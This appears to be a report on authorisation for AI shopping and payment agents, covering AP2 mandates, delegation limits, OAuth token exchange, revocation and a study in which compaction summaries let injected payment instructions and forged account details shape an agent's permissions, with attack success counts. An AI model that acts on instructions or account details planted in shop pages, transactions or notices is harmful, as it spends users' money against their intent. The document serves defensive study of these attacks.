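The $200 limit holds only if the agent can't use the mandate twice. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* forbids an agent from signing a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Developers can enforce this by keeping the signing key in ordinary code that the model can't override. Credential providers and card networks may also reject overlapping mandates, but the protocol doesn't require them to. If an attacker took over the agent's own software and the credential provider didn't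 track uses of the mandate, the agent could spend the $200 several times.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* identifies false mandates and coerced agents as weaknesses, and proposes keeping signing keys in secure hardware. It analyses the design of an earlier version of AP2 and does not test it with attacks. Secure hardware protects a key from theft, but a misled agent can still ask the hardware to sign. AP2's threat model lists signature checks as the defence against false mandates and spending limits as the defence against coerced agents. To test the spending limits, researchers could show AP2 agents hostile shop pages and count the purchases that pass every check but that users say they did not want.

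Payment companies have met the same difficulty. American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. The customer approves instructions such as a merchant and a budget, and the agent receives a payment credential tied to them. The company also promises that it will in future cover charges caused by registered agents' mistakes. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that this cover may exclude intent that is "subjective or non-verifiable", giving the examples "best" and "really nice", which people commonly use when they ask for a hotel. The framework had no live integrations at publication.

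### Narrowing authority from agent to agent

AP2 deals with one shopping agent. Its specification says that one agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another, but treats this as out of scope. Giving the second agent a copy of an open mandate would not work, because the mandate is tied to the first agent's key.

A sound rule for such a chain follows from least privilege. A child agent's authority should be at most the overlap of its parent's authority, the request it receives and the local policy:

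$$P_{\text{child}} \subseteq P_{\text{parent}} \cap R \cap L$$

Here $P$ is a set of permitted actions, $R$ is the set requested, and $L$ is the set that the organisation running the child allows. Suppose agent A may spend $200 on travel and asks agent B to book a flight for up to $150. B's operator lets it buy flights for up to $500, so B may spend up to $150. If the operator's limit were $100, B could spend only $100. B then asks agent C to compare fares. C may only search, even if its operator would normally let it book.

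ServiceNow's default is much looser, since an agent in Now Assist takes on all the roles of whoever invoked it.

Money needs an extra rule, because spending uses it up. If A keeps its $200 limit after giving B $150, together they can spend $350 although neither exceeds its own limit. A's limit must fall to $50 when it delegates, or both agents must draw on one balance:

$$s_A + s_B + s_C \le 200$$

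where $s$ is what each agent spends. Somebody has to keep that balance, and a service that sees only B's credential can't.

The rule also limits only the authority that passes down the chain, not the text that comes back up. If a fare page misleads C into reporting that a poor flight is the only one left, B may buy that flight for $149, even though C never exceeded its permission to search. B's purchase needs its own check, such as a comparison with a second source of fares.

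### Token exchange, expiry and revocation

Software commonly carries permissions in access tokens. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like a cinema ticket. If A gave B its own token, B could spend A's full $200, and so could anyone who stole the token from B.

OAuth, the standard that lets one application act for a user in another, has an extension called token exchange that avoids this. A presents its token to an authorisation server and asks for a new one for B. The server issues a token that works only at the airline's service, only for flights up to $150 and only for a short time. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for them, so the airline can record which agent took each action and for whom. B repeats the exchange to get C a search-only token.

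The standard lets the server decide how far to narrow each token, so the overlap rule holds only if the server applies it. Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels, such as "book flights". A $150 limit needs a more detailed format and an airline that checks it.

MCP's authorisation rules forbid a server from passing a token it has received to another service. Suppose the travel agent connects to a hotel-search server, which in turn calls a map service. If the server forwarded the agent's token, the map service could not tell whether the agent or the server was calling, and its log would record the wrong caller. If services accepted each other's tokens, a dishonest search server could also use the agent's token elsewhere. MCP therefore requires each server to reject tokens not issued for it and to obtain a separate token for any service it calls, so a server that is tricked can misuse only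 the access it was given for its own job.

Expiry limits how long a stolen or mistaken permission lasts. Revocation ends it earlier, but only if the cancellation reaches the service. Many services check a token's signature without contacting the issuer, which is fast and works during an outage, but they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. An agent whose token has been cancelled can therefore keep acting for up to five minutes if tokens last five minutes, or up to a day if they last a day.

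When agent A passes authority to B, and B passes it to C, cancelling A's authority should also cancel B's and C's. The issuer needs to record which tokens were derived from which, and no token should outlast the one it came from. Even prompt revocation can't undo a completed purchase.

Short lifetimes suit a flight search but not a request to buy concert tickets whenever they go on sale, which may take weeks. AP2's specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task. The documentation recommends giving users a way to see and manage their active mandates, but leaves others to define how users would manage them through an outside trusted surface. For long tasks, a developer could keep the user's limits valid for weeks while issuing payment credentials that last minutes. The agent would have to return for each credential, so the provider could check whether the user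 had cancelled.

### What happens when a model summarises the request

A token can carry a limit of $150 through any number of agents unchanged. But agents usually pass on the reasons behind a request in ordinary language, and each agent may reword them. For example, "Book the Tuesday flight if the client confirms" can become "book the Tuesday flight". The shorter version is easier to act on, but it omits the condition that made the purchase acceptable.

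Something similar happens inside a single agent during compaction. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects systems that work out an agent's permissions from the user's words. Its main example, Progent, has a model turn the user's message into a list of permitted tools and arguments, then blocks every other call.

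Progent takes the request from the latest user message. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the summary was inserted as the latest user message. An authoriser that reads this message therefore treats text written by a model as the user's own words.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the transfer. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and the new policy permits it.

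The researchers placed the same text in different roles to test whether the summary's position caused the problem. When the summary was a user message, the resulting policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. When it was a tool result, the policy named that account in none of 28 cases. In a separate run of 100 attacked tasks, injections succeeded 31 times under Progent after compaction and 33 times with no defence.

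Those runs used GPT-4o mini, an old model, to write the summaries. Newer models handled injected instructions much better, flagging the attacker's account or address as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. They rarely flagged it when the attacker wrote it as plain data. In the most worrying test, the user stated the landlord's account and asked what a notice said. The notice gave a different account as an ordinary fact, with no instruction. After compaction, the user asked to pay the rent.

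Progent never permitted a payment to the account named in the notice when it based its policy on the user's own words. When it used the summary instead, it permitted such a payment in 91 per cent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 per cent with a newer one. A newer agent acting under the policy based on the summary sent the money to that account in 33 of 80 runs.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the chance that the system permits a payment to an account when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $p_A$ the chance when an attacker wrote it. If the system sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it, then

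$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Here $P_L$ and $P_A$ describe the texts the system would see in the two cases, and TV is the total variation distance between them. It is 0 when the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. If forged notices look identical to real ones, a system that accepts 95 per cent of real account changes must also accept 95 per cent of forged ones. With a distance of 0.1, it must accept at least 85 per cent of forged ones.

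Under the proposed remedy, the agent still reads the summary, but the authoriser reads only the user's own messages, which the harness tags cryptographically on arrival and copies word for word. Before a new policy takes effect, software checks that every message is present, genuine and in order. If any check fails, the agent isn't allowed to do anything. An attacker can therefore block the agent but can't shape its permissions.

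The researchers reran 40 attacked tasks with several combinations of inputs:

| Permissions derived from | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| The latest user message | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| The user's tagged messages | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| The user's tagged messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
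| The user's tagged messages | Only the user's messages | 1 | 26 |
| The original request, before compaction | The full conversation | 2 | 27 |

Moving the summary into a tool result did almost as well here as the full remedy, but it fell short in the rent test. The request "Pay this month's rent" doesn't include an account, so a policy based on the latest message alone left the payee open every time. The tagged messages still included the account the user had stated earlier.

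OpenAI has taken a similar approach in Codex, whose action reviewer has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant instead of the user since 15 October 2026. The researchers built their own version of that rule and found that it protected the authoriser as long as everything stayed in one running program. It failed when the agent could write to a file that the harness later read back as user messages. The tags withstood all eight attacks, including those of this kind.

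The experiments changed how Progent normally works. It usually sets permissions once per session, so a later summary can't affect them. The researchers had it set permissions for each request instead, because with fixed permissions the agent finished a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when permissions were set per request. They also tested on replayed benchmark sessions and have not yet built the remedy into a commercial product. The remedy covers only what the user said. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, somebody has to authenticate the notice. AP2's signed checkout authenticates a merchant's offer, and its open mandates carry the user's limits past any summary unchanged.

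Fei and colleagues point out that the same confusion can arise in handoffs between agents, though they did not measure these. In Claude Code, a sub-agent receives its task as a user message that the parent agent wrote. The boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated depends on this confusion. For important limits, a harness could attach the user's original words, with their tag, to every handoff. This would show the sub-agent more of the conversation than it may need, which conflicts with data minimisation, so the harness should attach only the messages relevant to the task.

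### The dispute over standards

Agents from different companies can follow these practices only if the companies agree on formats and on whom to trust. The companies disagree about how soon anyone should set binding rules. In its March 2026 submission to NIST, Anthropic argued that developers are still trying many ways of connecting agents, and that prescribing security patterns now could lock in patterns that turn out to work badly. It asked NIST to focus on shared terms, measurement and the exchange of incident data, and to advise the industry bodies that write the standards.

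Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, take nearly the opposite view and want the field to pause large-scale deployment of agents that work across organisations until basic protections exist. Inside one company, a single authority can check identities and read all the logs. Across several companies, there may be no such authority, and privacy rules may forbid sharing the logs. A false statement from one firm's agent could then lead another firm's agent to take a harmful action that neither firm can trace. Ko and colleagues compare the present with the early internet, whose builders put connection first and spent decades adding security afterwards.

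Ko and colleagues describe plausible attacks and ways to measure them, but report no trials of their own showing how often such failures occur. A general pause would also stop low-risk uses, such as two companies' agents agreeing on a meeting time. Anthropic's position has the opposite weakness, because it sells agents and would bear the cost of strict rules, while other people may be harmed by waiting.

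The two positions conflict more over whole designs than over particular properties. A regulator could require that delegated authority never grows, that credentials expire and that services reject tokens meant for other services, without saying how agents should divide their work. These requirements come from older software and don't depend on how language models develop. It is too early to set similar requirements for intent, because nobody has a reliable way to check whether a purchase matches a request for a "really nice" hotel.

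Industry groups are writing rules for agent payments. A second FIDO group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how agents prove whom they act for. EMVCo, which manages the specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised an agent to do. Visa, Mastercard and American Express are also building their own products, so a merchant may have to support several systems.

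Identity standards also raise a dispute over who controls access to the web. Anthropic wants agents to identify themselves so that site owners can tell them from malicious bots. It warns that if network companies use this information to block or charge agents by default, honest developers will have a reason to hide what their agents are. Anthropic has a financial interest here, since its own agents browse the web and it would pay those charges. But the incentive it describes is real, and a standard that lets dishonest agents avoid blocks and charges by ignoring it would do little for security.

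NIST's work was still at an early stage when Anthropic wrote in March 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published technical work on testing for agent hijacking in January 2025 and was collecting public comments on agent security. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence was preparing a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. Neither a request for comments nor a concept paper sets requirements for developers. Anthropic would like NIST to build test environments that resemble real deployments. A test of delegation could give A, B and C the permissions in the flight example, plant a false fare in C's search results, and record whether B spends money the user did not intend to spend.
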